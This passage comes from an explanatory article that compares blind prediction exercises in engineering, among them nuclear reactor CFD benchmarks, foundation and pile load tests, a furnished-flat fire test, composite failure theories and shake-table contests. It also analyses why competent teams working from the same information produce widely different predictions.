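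The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency judged that only the second team's simulation gave acceptable and consistent results for both velocity and concentration. That verdict may be a little harsh, because the team that came second overall had an average timing error of 222 seconds and was among the most accurate on concentration and temperature. But most of the entries would fail even under a more lenient standard.

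The error also depended on the quantity being predicted. The table shows the organisers' scores divided by the range each quantity covered in the test, which makes scores in seconds comparable with scores in degrees.

| Quantity | Smallest average error | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at which helium fell below 20% | 3% | 13% | 211% |
| Helium concentration over time | 2% | 5% | 31% |
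| Velocity, including its fluctuations | 3% | 11% | 23% |
| Temperature | 5% | 15% | 44% |

Concentration looks easiest to predict partly because the helium content settles at about 15% everywhere once the gas has mixed. A team can therefore have the layer breaking up at the wrong time and still be right for long periods before and after. The timing score doesn't count those periods. Timing also matters more to a safety analyst, because it determines how long an explosive pocket might last. Many teams got temperatures wrong because they ignored the heat that the gas loses to the vessel walls, but this probably had little effect on their predictions of the mixing.

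Some of the disagreement arose before the jet had done anything unusual. After 111 seconds, it was still behaving much like an ordinary jet in open air, for which textbooks give a formula:

speed on the centreline / average speed at the pipe = K × d / (y − y₀)

Here d is the pipe's diameter, y is the height, y₀ is the height from which the jet appears to spread, and K is a constant, measured at between 5.4 and 6.5 in experiments. Two metres above the pipe, the formula gives between 0.95 and 1.26 m/s, and PSI measured about 1.0 m/s. About half the teams had used standard turbulence models with reasonably fine grids. Only one of these teams predicted the speed at this point accurately, and the largest error was about 40%. Teams that predicted the jet's speed badly usually predicted the erosion badly too, with several exceptions.

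This plainly exasperated the organisers. Very few teams seemed to have checked that their model could reproduce a simple jet, although plenty of measurements were available for comparison. At least part of the spread in the final answers therefore came from a problem the field had already solved. Some may also have come from the conditions at the mouth of the pipe, which the organisers had specified but the teams interpreted freely. The entries assumed turbulence strengths there ranging from 0% to 20%. A later PANDA benchmark removed much of this freedom by prescribing a common model.

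Using more computing time did not reliably improve predictions. The longest simulation would have taken a single processor 10,752 days, and it came last of the 18 teams in the overall ranking. The winning simulation needed 487 processor-days and the fourth-placed one only 24. One team using GOTHIC, a program made for containments, came fourth on erosion time with a very coarse grid of 8,000 cells, while another GOTHIC user, with 4,000 cells, came thirteenth. The organisers concluded that success with such coarse grids depends strongly on the user's experience. They also noted that the most accurate teams had simulated earlier PANDA tests, which makes their success weaker evidence that they could predict an unfamiliar facility.

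### Hot and cold water in a pipe

Three years before the PANDA test, the NEA had completed a blind benchmark on a smaller and much shorter flow, the mixing of hot and cold streams where two pipes join. The streams mix unevenly, so the temperature at the pipe wall fluctuates. The metal expands and contracts in response and may eventually crack, as it did at the Civaux-1 reactor in France in 1998. Fluctuations of up to a few cycles per second are the most dangerous, because the metal warms and cools too slowly to follow faster ones.

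*A CFD Benchmarking Exercise Based on Flow Mixing in a T-Junction* (Smith, Mahaffy and Angele, 2011) describes the test, which the Swedish power company Vattenfall ran in a transparent half-scale model. Water at 36 °C flowed down a 100 mm wide pipe into a horizontal 140 mm wide pipe carrying water at 19 °C. The 29 teams predicted the average velocities and temperatures downstream and how much each fluctuated.

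The T-junction scores are less informative than those for PANDA because they show which teams did best but not how wrong they were. For each comparison with the measurements, the organisers ranked the teams from 1 to 29, then added up the ranks. We therefore can't compare the spread with that of the peak forces in the titanium sheet. But for the velocity profiles that Smith and colleagues plot, the four best entries were within the measurement uncertainty for both the average flow and the fluctuations. That makes the best T-junction predictions look much better than most of the PANDA ones. Getting within the uncertainty was slightly easier for the fluctuations, because their measurement uncertainty was roughly 10%, about double that of the averages.

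A harder test was whether the simulations reproduced the frequency of the velocity fluctuations. The measured velocities had a peak in their frequency spectrum near 3.5 cycles per second, within the range that can damage a pipe, and the peak was clear in more than 30 sets of measurements. The best team reproduced it in 27 of them, and 19 of the 29 teams did so in more than five. Results on this test did not closely track results on the other measures. The entry that ranked first on temperature matched the peak only eight times. It had submitted 5.9 seconds of flow, while the three entries with the most matches had each submitted at least 15 seconds. A plant engineer who chose a method by its temperature ranking could therefore have picked one that missed the damaging frequency in most cases.

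Large-eddy simulation, which calculates the larger swirls in a flow directly and approximates only the smallest, took the first nine places for both velocity and temperature. The best entry for velocity used 70.5 million grid cells. Scale-adaptive simulation, a less demanding method, took four of the last five places for velocity.

The T-junction rankings were a poor guide to PANDA, where the order was almost reversed. Scale-adaptive simulation produced the one acceptable entry, while the three teams that used large-eddy simulation came 12th, 15th and 17th on erosion time. The likely reason is the amount of computing required. A T-junction team had to simulate a few seconds of flow in a short length of pipe, but a PANDA team had to simulate two hours in a vessel of 90 cubic metres. None of the PANDA teams had enough computing power to use cells small enough for large-eddy simulation to work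 well.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) ran another benchmark between these two, on water flowing through a bundle of rods, and 25 teams submitted blind predictions. Reactor fuel rods stand in a tight array with metal grids between them, and small vanes on the grids stir the water to improve cooling. KAERI built a five-by-five array of rods at 2.67 times the size of real fuel and pumped water through it at 1.5 m/s. The teams predicted the water's average velocity, its fluctuations and the amount of swirl at four distances beyond the grid.

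*Canadian Participation in OECD/NEA-KAERI Rod Bundle Benchmark for CFD Codes* (Szymanski, Chang and colleagues, 2012) describes a gap in the information that teams received. KAERI had measured the flow without a grid so that teams could use it as the starting condition for their simulations. But the rods blocked the instruments' view, and the measurements covered too little of the channel to be much use. The three Canadian teams each had to find another way to specify the incoming water. Teams that receive the same information may therefore simulate slightly different problems, even when the organiser is careful.

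### Flooding a hot core

The most recent of these benchmarks with published results concerns the last stage of a major leak. After a large pipe breaks, the fuel rods lose their water and heat up, and emergency pumps refill the core from below. The metal cladding around the fuel may keep getting hotter until the water reaches it and cools it abruptly, which is called quenching. Regulators require the cladding to stay below 1,204 °C. They also care about how long it stays hot, because hot cladding oxidises.

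The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Rod Bundle Heat Transfer (RBHT) Project Phase I Summary Report* (2025) covers 16 tests on a bundle of 45 rods at Pennsylvania State University. Teams first received the full results of 11 tests for calibration. For the other five, they received only the measured starting conditions, the flow of water and the heating power. Fourteen organisations, including regulators, research institutes and reactor companies, simulated these blind tests with eight different programs.

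Most teams got the quench time wrong even in a blind test that should have been relatively easy. Water entered at 10 cm per second, and the calibration data included tests at 5 and 15 cm per second with the same pressure and water temperature, so teams could interpolate between known results. Users of a program called TRACE predicted that the hottest part of the bundle would quench 100 to 300 seconds later than it did. Users of another program, RELAP5, predicted a time about 100 seconds too early. These errors are large, given that the whole bundle took a little over 400 seconds to quench in the calibration test at 15 cm per second.

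The same programs had made similar errors in that calibration test, where TRACE was about 100 to 150 seconds late and RELAP5 was much too early. The teams could not make their models match the measurements even though they had them. Much of the error in the blind test was therefore probably not caused by having to predict without seeing the measurements, and the teams had some warning of it.

Another blind test took place at a pressure of 412 kPa, so the teams had to extrapolate well beyond the 276 kPa of the calibration tests, but water entered at only 2.5 cm per second. Every entry rated at least "fair" on quench time, and five rated good or excellent. The organisers defined "fair" as a prediction with significant deficiencies that is not acceptable overall. The speed of the water seems to have mattered more than whether the pressure was familiar.

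In this slower test, nearly everyone predicted correctly where the cladding would get hottest, which required little skill because the heaters were strongest at that height. They were much worse at predicting how hot it would get. The hardest quantity to predict was the share of the incoming water that steam would carry out of the top of the bundle as liquid. All but one of the entries overestimated it. Twelve participants also calculated uncertainty bounds, and the measured share often fell outside them.

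Users of the same program also disagreed widely. The organisers call this the user effect, meaning differences caused by the analyst's choices rather than by the software or the theory. Two Korean organisations using versions of a program called SPACE obtained significantly different quench times in the test at 10 cm per second, as they had in the calibration tests.

The direction of the errors matters for safety. In the slower blind test, all the TRACE simulations overpredicted the cladding temperature, and all the RELAP5 simulations underpredicted it. An analyst using TRACE might have restricted a reactor's operation unnecessarily, while one using RELAP5 would have expected a larger safety margin than the rods had.

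## Do other branches of engineering show the same spread?

Predictions in several other fields have spread at least as widely as those for tearing metal and reactor cooling. Engineers submitted 50 predictions of the load that a small concrete footing on soft clay could carry, ranging from 130 to 2,239 kN. The footing carried 205 kN. Simulations of a fire in a furnished living room reached flashover, when the fire suddenly spreads to everything in the room, between 80 and 850 seconds after ignition, except for one that never reached it. The real room reached flashover after 300 seconds. But engineers in these and related fields have also made some good predictions, such as how the roof of a full-size steel hospital would move in a simulated earthquake.

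### Foundations in soft clay and silt

A footing is a block that spreads a building's weight over the ground. Designing one for soft clay is routine, so the results in *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* by Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone (2017) are surprising. The researchers built two almost identical footings, each 1.8 m square, at a test site in Ballina, Australia, and stacked concrete blocks on them until the ground gave way. Entrants could download data from more than 15 boreholes and several kinds of strength test. Of the 50 predictions, 23 came from practising engineers, 16 from academics and 11 from undergraduates. Accuracy did not depend strongly on an entrant's group.

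Forty-one of the 50 predictions were too high. The median was 333 kN, 62% above the measured capacity, so a typical entrant would have thought the footing much safer than it was. The coefficient of variation was 88%, but two entries above 1,700 kN account for much of that spread. Without them the coefficient is 38%, still more than five times the figure for the slow tests on Sandia's titanium sheet.

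Many entrants used a standard formula:

capacity = A × (N_c × s_u + N_q × q)

A is the area of the base, s_u is the shear strength of the clay, and q is the pressure of any soil pressing down beside the footing. N_c and N_q are textbook factors. The footing stood in a pit with a gap around it, so the second term drops out. The most accurate entrant took N_c as 6 and s_u as 10 kPa, which gives 3.24 × 6 × 10 = 194 kN, and rounded this up to 200 kN. The least accurate entrant used the same formula but predicted 2,239 kN, which would require clay more than 11 times as strong if the other values were unchanged. Doherty and colleagues could not tell from the submission which values the entrant had used.

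They also checked whether the site data had been good enough by running one simple finite element model with six different measurements of the clay's strength. The calculated capacities ranged from 152 to 274 kN, and four of the six were within about 7% of the measured capacity. This calculation was not blind, but its largest error was 33%, whereas more than half of the entrants overestimated the capacity by more than 50%.

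The settlement predictions were even more scattered. Under half the failure load, the footings sank 6 mm. The predictions ranged from 0.1 mm to more than 1.2 m, with a median of about 25 mm. Some of these errors were large as percentages but small in absolute terms, and 38% of the entrants were within 10 mm of the right answer. Many entrants also calculated the settlement under too heavy a load, because they used half of their own estimate of the failure load, which was too high.

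Predictions were better in a contest on a pile, a long column driven into the ground to support a structure. *Evaluating Uncertainty Associated with Engineering Judgement in Predicting the Lateral Response* (2022) covers 29 predictions from 24 entrants. The organisers pushed a model pile sideways in a centrifuge at 80 times normal gravity, which made a tube 14 mm wide behave like a pile 1.1 m wide. The laboratory had prepared the soil as a uniform silt, so entrants did not have to interpret the irregular layers of a natural site.

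When the top of the pile had moved by 0.4 pile diameters, the median predicted load was 11% too high, and the coefficient of variation was 20% after the organisers removed outliers. At a movement of half a diameter, the median prediction of the greatest bending moment (a measure of how strongly the pile is bent) was only 6% too high. The median prediction of where the pile would bend most was 10.5 m below the surface, close to the measured 10 m, and all the predictions were between 7 and 13 m.

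In one of the tests, the spread depended heavily on which quantity was being predicted. The organisers pushed and pulled the pile with a fixed force of 153 kN, and entrants predicted both how far it would move and how strongly it would bend. For the first cycle, the coefficient of variation was 157% for the movement but 14% for the bending. Without outliers, the figures were 40% and 7%. This is probably because entrants knew the force and the height at which it acted, which largely determine the bending. The movement depends much more on soil stiffness, which each entrant had to estimate.

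The good agreement on bending may be partly luck. The epoxy protecting the instruments made the pile about 15% stiffer than the entrants had been told, and its surface was smoother. When the organisers recalculated the pile's response with the correct values, the load hardly changed, but the maximum bending moment rose by 17% at a small displacement and fell by 6% at a large one.

### A fire in a furnished flat

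Fires in real rooms are hard to predict because each burning object changes how much heat reaches the next. In July 2006, researchers furnished the living room of a flat in a 23-storey Glasgow tower block with a sofa, desks, computers and full bookcases. They lit a wastepaper basket containing newspaper and half a litre of heptane, a flammable liquid. *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2009) compared the fire with ten simulations by seven teams.

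The teams had far more information than a fire engineer normally gets. They received a measured plan of the furniture, 50 photographs, a description of every item, and the heat output of a replica sofa that the researchers had partly burned in a laboratory. They also saw news reports and a short video of the fire from outside, and they knew that the researchers had broken a window pane after 800 seconds. The exercise was therefore not perfectly blind, although the teams had none of the measurements from inside the flat.

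Four simulations put flashover between 720 and 850 seconds, close to the moment when the window broke. Four others put it between 80 and 200 seconds. Only one, at 290 seconds, was close to the measured 300, but it predicted a peak average smoke temperature of 500 °C when the instruments recorded 750 °C. The same team submitted a second simulation, made with a simpler program, that got the temperature nearly right at 790 °C but put flashover at 850 seconds.

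Eight of the ten simulations used the same program, FDS 4, yet their predicted flashover times covered the whole range from 80 to 850 seconds. As in the Sandia and PANDA exercises, an accurate prediction of an overall quantity did not guarantee accurate local predictions. The simulation that best predicted the fire's total heat output, with an error of about 10%, overestimated temperatures at some points in the room by up to 200% while the fire was growing.

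Variability in the fire itself doesn't seem to explain the spread in predictions. The researchers also burned an identically furnished flat two floors below, using less heptane and letting in much more air, and flashover came within 10 seconds of the time in the first flat. Two fires are too few to measure the experimental scatter properly, and the researchers had arranged the furniture so that the fire would spread consistently. Even so, 10 seconds is tiny compared with the disagreement among the nine simulations that predicted flashover, whose predicted times had a coefficient of variation of 73%.

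The simulations improved once modellers knew the result, but they were still inaccurate. In *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One*, Rein, Jahn and Torero (2011) reconstructed the heat output from further laboratory tests and adjusted the uncertain parameters. Their simulations still differed from the measurements by 10 to 50% for the average temperature of the hot smoke layer and by 20 to 200% for temperatures at individual points.

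### Composite materials

The World-Wide Failure Exercise asked the inventors of rival theories to apply their own theories to the same cases, which largely ruled out the possibility that a wrong prediction came from a good theory applied badly. Each theory gives a rule for when a composite made of strong fibres set in plastic will break. Manufacturers usually build up these composites in layers, with the fibres running in different directions. The material can fail in several ways, depending on how the load pulls, squeezes or shears it.

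In the first part of the exercise, the inventors described their theories in full and gave their predictions (Hinton, Soden and Kaddour, 1999, *On the Maturity of World-Wide Failure Theories*). The organisers had already compared the predictions with each other in *A comparison of the predictive capabilities of current failure theories* (Soden, Hinton and Kaddour, 1998). The theories covered many combinations of load, so the results cannot be summarised as a single range like the one for the footing.

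The later results are weaker evidence about prediction. According to Christensen, whose theory was among the 12 tested, the inventors revised their theories after the blind comparison with the data. He and another inventor, Hashin, had declined to take part, so other people applied their theories. In its *Critique of the WWFE*, the software company ESRD quotes a further complaint that several participants calibrated their theories on test data and then "predicted" the same data.

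A second exercise extended the problem to loads in three dimensions. Onera, the French aerospace laboratory, reports that it got the best results of the 12 laboratories invited, and that manufacturers consider such rankings when they choose simulation tools. As with the T-junction rankings, this ranking does not show how large the errors were. In a later, smaller blind comparison, three models of how fibre bundles break predicted significantly different strengths.

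### Buildings on shake tables

Earthquake engineers test structures on shake tables, platforms that move like the ground in an earthquake. Contests to predict the results of these tests have produced some of the widest spreads on record, but also some of the best predictions.

Predictions spread most widely for stone buildings. In the European project SERA, researchers built two adjoining stone houses at half scale, with irregular stones and weak mortar like those in many old town centres. They shook the houses with a recording of a 1979 earthquake in Montenegro. Twelve groups submitted 13 predictions. For strong shaking, the coefficient of variation was 58–74% for the horizontal force at the base of the building and 160–268% for displacements. The groups disagreed most about how far the joint between the two houses would open.

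The accuracy of these predictions is harder to judge because the table shook the houses more violently than planned, so the organisers had to compare the measurements with predictions for a later, stronger run. The researchers had also strengthened the damaged houses before some of the tests used in the comparison. But the errors in displacement were too large for these problems to explain them all. Only three entries got the order of magnitude right. All three used the discrete element method, which represents a wall as separate blocks that can slide and come apart. Most of the others predicted far too little movement. Another entry, which used a simpler calculation with rigid blocks, correctly identified every way the walls would be damaged but badly underestimated the shaking needed to start the damage.

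Predictions in two earlier contests on simpler masonry buildings had coefficients of variation between 32 and 63%, which suggests that the joint between the houses made the problem harder. *Blind Prediction Competition*, a newer contest on single walls, invited predictions by 30 April 2026 for seven full-scale stone walls, with tests planned for May at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. The tests apply a steady sideways push without shaking, so the contest could help show how much of the disagreement comes from the masonry itself.

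The second shake-table contest used an aluminium slab resting on four hollow steel columns. The columns were each a metre tall and stood on the table without being fixed to it, so they tipped and rolled around on their edges when the table moved. Small differences at the start can completely change how such a structure moves, so repeated tests with the same shaking often give different results. Some researchers had concluded that nobody could predict its behaviour at all.

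The organisers therefore changed the question. They generated two sets of 100 artificial earthquakes, one modelled on the 1940 El Centro earthquake and the other on the more intense 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake, and recorded how far the slab moved in each of the 200 tests (Vassiliou, Broccardo and colleagues, 2021, *Blind Prediction Contest on the Shake Table Tests*). Entrants had to predict, for every distance u, the share F(u) of tests in which the slab would move no further than u, rather than the result of any single test.

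Predicting the distribution of movements is easier than predicting each one, because errors in individual tests can cancel. Suppose the slab moves 10 mm in one test and 30 mm in another, and a model predicts 30 mm for the first and 10 mm for the second. Each prediction is off by 20 mm, but the predicted distribution is exactly right. The distribution is also more useful to a bridge designer, since nobody knows in advance which earthquake will strike. But errors do not cancel if a model underpredicts the slab's movement in nearly every test.

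The organisers scored each of the 13 entries by the largest gap between the two curves:

distance = maximum over u of |F_predicted(u) − F_measured(u)|

A distance of 0 means the curves are identical, and 1 means the predicted and measured displacements do not overlap. For the stronger earthquakes, the best entry had a distance of 0.06, the median was 0.27 and the worst was 0.99. For the weaker ones, the best was 0.25, the median 0.48 and the worst 1.00.

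Vassiliou and colleagues concluded that the entrants had predicted the distributions relatively well. That is fair for the best entries on the stronger earthquakes but generous for the entries as a whole. By a common statistical rule, the distance between two independent sets of 100 results from the same distribution will exceed about 0.19 only one time in 20. Five entries were within that limit for the stronger earthquakes, and none was for the weaker ones. A median distance of 0.48 means that a typical entry misjudged the share of tests below some displacement by 48 percentage points.

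Neither of the two main modelling approaches was clearly better. Finite element models took both first and last place overall. Three of the four discrete element models finished in the top five, but with so few entries the organisers saw no basis for recommending either approach. However, *Shake table testing of a rocking podium* (Vassiliou, Broccardo and colleagues, 2021), the journal article on the contest, reports that entrants who left out Rayleigh damping, a standard mathematical device that makes a simulated vibration die away, did better.

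The hospital contest is the clearest success. In December 2020, researchers in Japan shook a full-size steel hospital with two buildings, one fixed to its foundations and the other resting on isolators, flexible supports that reduce the shaking. Kurata, Gipson and colleagues (2022) report in *2020 Blind Prediction Competition for Integrated Complex Structural and Nonstructural Assessment* that the 18 predictions were mostly accurate for the structure's overall response. Several teams predicted almost exactly both the isolated building's roof acceleration and how far it would slide on its supports.

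The teams were less accurate about the behaviour of individual parts of the frame, such as how much the base of a column would rotate, although they had received test results for some of those parts. The contest also covered medical equipment. In a later phase, when teams already had some of the measurements, the winner correctly predicted the damage to an incubator and a dialysis machine but not their movements over time. However, any slide of up to 4 cm counted as the lowest damage category, so a team could be several centimetres out and still predict the right category.

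We should discount this success somewhat, because Kurata and colleagues plotted only the most accurate predictions. They did not give the errors of the rest, so we can't compare the spread with that of the footing or fire predictions. Eighty-one teams had registered, so dropouts may have made the result look better, as in the nuclear benchmarks.

### What the better predictions had in common

The good predictions were mostly about the overall response of a structure. The movement of a whole roof depends on the combined stiffness of many beams and columns, so an error in one of them may hardly matter. The rotation of one column base depends on conditions at that spot. In the pile test, basic mechanics determined much of the bending, whatever the entrant assumed about the soil. Small errors matter much more for flashover, because a slightly hotter or cooler start can decide when the next object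 ignites, and the error then grows as the fire spreads.

Asking about many trials helped in the rocking contest, but only for models without a large bias. Some finite element models greatly underpredicted the slab's movement in nearly all the tests, and adding more earthquakes would not have corrected that.

Familiarity with similar cases probably helps too, though the evidence is mixed. Engineers have decades of experience with steel frames, and the most accurate PANDA teams had simulated earlier tests in the same vessel. But footings on clay are just as familiar, and those predictions were among the worst, possibly because engineers rarely find out how much load a real footing could have carried. Doherty and colleagues put normal working loads at a quarter to a half of a footing's capacity, so if a designer overestimates the strength of the clay by 60%, the building will usually still stand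 and the designer won't discover the error.

The table covers the exercises whose results reduce to a few numbers.

| Exercise | Entries | Quantity | Range of predictions | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footing on soft clay | 50 | Load at failure | 130 to 2,239 kN | 205 kN |
| Footing on soft clay | 50 | Settlement at half the failure load | 0.1 to 1,256 mm | 6 mm |
| Pile in a centrifuge | 29 | Depth of greatest bending, at half a diameter of movement | 7 to 13 m | 10 m |
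| Fire in a furnished flat | 10 | Time to flashover | 80 to 850 s; one predicted none | 300 s |
| Fire in a furnished flat | 10 | Peak average smoke temperature | 200 to 1,150 °C | 750 °C |
| Adjoining stone houses | 13 | Displacements in strong shaking | Coefficient of variation 160 to 268% | Larger than most predictions |
| Rocking slab, stronger earthquakes | 13 | Distance from the measured distribution | 0.06 to 0.99 | 0 would be a perfect match |
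| Rocking slab, weaker earthquakes | 13 | Distance from the measured distribution | 0.25 to 1.00 | 0 would be a perfect match |

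## Why do competent teams with the same information disagree?

A written description of a test leaves each team with dozens of choices, and competent teams make them differently. Some of the choices concern physics that nobody fully understands. Others are practical, such as how finely to divide the model or where to read off the answer, and these have caused some of the largest differences. In one exercise, several teams used the same software to calculate a slow, smooth flow whose equations are not in dispute. Two teams got almost the same answer, and another got less than half that value.

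### Where the errors come from

After the 2012 challenge, Sandia's organisers listed six sources of error, following a scheme that the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2001. The examples in the table come from the first two Sandia challenges.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | An input has the wrong value | Teams modelled the notch as drawn, but most of the real notches were wider |
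| Model inadequacy | The equations do not describe the material correctly | A common rule makes the titanium too strong in shear |
| Residual variability | Nature varies in ways the model leaves out | Titanium specimens pulled slowly cracked at openings from 2.48 to 3.36 mm |
| Parametric variability | The analyst does not know a value and lets it range | Tensile tests on the steel fitted two very different failure values |
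| Observation error | The calibration tests are misleading | Shear specimens slipped in their grips |
| Numerical error | The computer solves the equations inaccurately | Elements are too large to capture a narrow band of strain |

One prediction can contain all six, and they can partly cancel each other out. Separating them takes many extra simulations, which the volunteer teams rarely had time to run.

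The list omits plain mistakes. In 2012, teams misread questions, reported the wrong numbers or made dubious assumptions, and the organisers were surprised by how much this mattered. They concluded that such mistakes could outweigh everything else in a prediction, good or bad.

For the titanium round, Boyce and colleagues listed five things a team needs: a realistic law for the material, good values for its parameters, a sound numerical solution, realistic supports and loading, and a correct interpretation of the result. A failure in any one of these can make the prediction badly wrong.

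### From the material to the reported number

Teams already differed over when the metal starts to deform permanently. The most widely used rule, named after von Mises, needs only the stress σ at which the metal yields in a tensile test. It then gives the yield stress in shear:

τ = σ / √3 ≈ 0.58σ

An older rule, Tresca's, gives τ = σ / 2. The titanium yielded in shear at about 0.51σ, close to Tresca's value and about 0.88 times the von Mises value. A team that used von Mises and calibrated only on tensile tests therefore overestimated the metal's shear yield strength by about 14%. This mattered because the specimen could fail in either tension or shear, and two teams found that using von Mises made the crack more likely to take the wrong path. Eight of the 14 teams used a law that allowed for the lower shear strength, at least approximately.

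Teams agreed even less about when the metal tears. In 2012, Xue used a damage model that distinguishes tension from shear, while the University of Texas team assumed that the steel fails at a critical strain. These were two of the most successful entries. In 2014, too, teams with simple failure rules did about as well as teams with elaborate ones, so researchers had little reason to drop either approach.

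After choosing a law, a team must set the constants in it, and the calibration data often don't determine them. One of the 2012 teams used a "tearing parameter", a running total of strain that is weighted more heavily when the metal is under greater tension. The steel bars in the tensile tests broke at somewhat different strains, so the team could justify a critical value of either 0.90 or 1.50. More elaborate laws can have several dozen such constants.

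A model that fits the calibration data more closely does not necessarily predict better. Some of the titanium teams described hardening with a simple formula, and others used a flexible curve through many points. The four teams that were most accurate up to the peak force all used formulas. One team suggested that a flexible curve is hard to calibrate because it has more numbers to set from the same few tests. Four teams are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

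The teams also did not all use the same information, although they had received the same packet. Team A did not calibrate its model on the shear tests. Team B used them and added published measurements of the same alloy.

#### The loading pins

The most common error in the 2014 challenge was in modeling how the testing machine held the titanium sheet, rather than how the sheet fractured. The machine pulled the sheet by pins through two holes, and the sheet could turn slightly around the pins as it deformed. Some teams modeled the metal at the edge of the holes as held in a way that prevented this. A sheet that cannot turn is harder to pull open, so their models predicted too much force for a given opening. Several teams overestimated the initial stiffness by more than 10%, and none underestimated it by that much.

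Boyce and colleagues think that realistic pins would have brought all the predictions closer to the measured stiffness. They speculate that teams did better on this point in 2012 because that year's packet included tests on specimens pulled by pins. The switch to shear tests may therefore have solved one problem but made teams less likely to model the pins realistically.

The teams disagreed about the force before their models of tearing made any difference. In the slow tests, it took between 14,240 and 15,200 N to open the first slot by 1 mm. Excluding Team L, the predictions ranged from 14,830 to 20,982 N. Their coefficient of variation was 11%, compared with only 7% at the peak force.

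Modelling the pins more realistically did not always improve the prediction. Team A first let the metal at the holes move sideways, and the simulated sheet wrongly began to break at the top hole. The team then prevented the sideways movement, which gave the right crack path, and submitted that version. After the blind phase, it modelled the pins more realistically, as rigid cylinders, and the break moved back to the top hole. The unrealistic restriction on sideways movement had probably cancelled out some other error.

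#### Elements and solvers

Before a metal tears, its strain concentrates in a narrow band. In many simulations the width of this band depends on element size, so smaller elements give a higher strain and an earlier failure. A failure strain calibrated with one element size may therefore be wrong for another. Most teams tried to use elements of similar size for the calibration specimens and the challenge specimen, but this was not always practical. Across teams, element sizes in the important regions ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 mm.

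#### Reading off the answer

Each point, or node, along the loaded edge of a model carries only part of the force. Team L read its figure at a single node, so the figure was far too small.

Team A made a related error in the opposite direction. It extracted the force from nodes at the loading hole, where the metal in its model was deforming severely, and this contributed to its prediction of 33,600 N for the fast test. When it later extracted the force from the rigid cylinders instead, its curve came closer to the measurements. The two most extreme force predictions in the round were therefore at least partly due to how the teams extracted the force, which was the last and simplest step. Boyce and colleagues note that teams tend to do this step in a hurry as the deadline approaches.

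### What happens when everyone must use the same model

If teams disagree because they choose different models, prescribing one model should bring their predictions closer. PSI tried this with a second helium test in its PANDA vessel. *Synthesis of a CFD Benchmark Exercise Based on a Test*, by Andreani, Gaikwad and colleagues, describes the exercise. The test resembled the earlier one, but the jet was steam, and a horizontal plate 20 cm across was in its path, one metre above the mouth of the pipe. The gas in the vessel was fully mixed within about 600 seconds.

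The organisers asked for two blind predictions. For one, teams had to use a common model that fixed the geometry, starting conditions, treatment of heat and turbulence model. The turbulence model was the standard k-ε model, which describes turbulence by its energy (k) and the rate at which that energy dissipates (ε). For the other, teams could use whatever model they thought best. The organisers received 13 common-model predictions and 10 best-estimate ones.

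Only three of the 13 common-model simulations predicted the mixing time well. Most of the others predicted mixing that was much too fast or much too slow. The results varied about as widely as in the earlier PANDA benchmark, in which teams could choose their own models. A few teams had entered the wrong steam temperature or helium distribution, which explains their errors, but the other results also varied widely.

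The physics was nearly the same in every simulation, so the differences had to come from the grid, the numerical method or details the instructions left open, such as how to treat the gas next to a wall. The number of cells ranged from 20,000 to more than a million, but this did not explain the differences. Some grids of very different sizes gave similar results, and results also varied widely among some grids of similar size. Andreani and colleagues suspect that the arrangement of the cells mattered more, particularly around the plate.

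In all the common-model simulations, the gas heated up more sharply than in the test and ended up too hot. One possible reason is that the instructions excluded radiation, although steam absorbs and emits infrared heat. Prescribing the physics hardly reduced the spread, and it may have introduced a shared bias.

The best-estimate predictions also varied widely. Two teams using the same program and very similar models got results that were far apart with the common model but nearly the same with their own choices. The effect of a grid seems to depend on the turbulence model and other settings, so a team cannot assume that a grid that worked well in one simulation will work well in another.

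#### What the open phase resolved

The organisers then released all the measurements and asked teams to build up to the full test in steps. PSI supplied results from simpler tests with the same plate but no helium, in which it had mapped the gas velocity above the plate. Teams could check the flow first, then the temperatures, and then return to the original problem. An optional step used an older test with helium but no plate.

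Without the plate, the three teams that had also worked on the other steps predicted the breakup of the helium layer accurately, even though their grids differed greatly. The small plate had therefore caused much of the difficulty. The bend in the supply pipe, which some participants had suspected of making the jet lopsided, had only a minor effect. Changing the turbulence model mattered less than expected, and apparently less than changing the grid. Radiation sped up the mixing, but the evidence on how to model it was contradictory.

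But the full test remained difficult even for teams that knew the result. Three teams clearly improved on their blind best estimates. Three others got almost the same result as before, although one had gone back to its original grid and settings. A team from the Jülich research centre in Germany had been fairly accurate in the simpler steps, but its simulation still mixed the gas too fast. PSI's own team got the mixing time right even though its simulated gas velocity was far too low. Its coarse grid smeared the helium artificially, which probably compensated for the low velocity.

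Andreani and colleagues conclude that the user's numerical and physical assumptions affect the results about as much as differences between models do. It would be unfair to blame all of this user effect on carelessness, because the simulations took hundreds of hours of computing and only a few teams could compare more than two grids in the blind phase.

### One heated room and 32 teams

A much simpler flow produced a similar result. *Computational fluid dynamics predictions of non-isothermal ventilation flow* (van Hooff, Nielsen and Li, 2018) describes a 2016 workshop to which 32 teams submitted 55 simulations. The workshop followed up the 19-team airflow exercise, and again there were no measurements to check the simulations against. The layout was similar, except that the wall below the slot was warm. The suggested room was 50 m long and 5 m high, and a personal computer could run the calculation.

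Teams varied the heating, which the organisers measured by the Archimedes number:

Ar = βgHΔT / u₀²

Here β is the expansion of air per degree, g is gravity, H is the height of the room, ΔT is the temperature difference between the outgoing and incoming air, and u₀ is the speed of the incoming air. A larger value means buoyancy matters more compared with the push of the jet. The main quantity of interest was again the distance from the wall to where the stream attaches.

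With no heating, the predicted distances ranged from about 12 to 48 m, which is nearly the whole length of the room. Three-quarters of the participants used the same program, Fluent. Heating made the flow more complicated but did not increase the spread, so teams' choices about the unheated flow were enough to produce the spread.

The turbulence model was one important choice. In most simulations with k-ε models, the attachment point was 16 to 32 m from the wall. With k-ω models, which replace the dissipation rate with a related quantity, it tended to be 40 to 48 m away. In some k-ω simulations, the stream would have come down beyond the end of the room, so its attachment point couldn't be determined.

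But teams using the same family of models disagreed too. The k-ε simulations alone covered almost the entire range. In the earlier 19-team workshop, Peng and colleagues found the same for a single version of k-ε, RNG. At the highest flow speed that most teams simulated, the four RNG results ranged from 3 to 8 times the height of the step below the slot.

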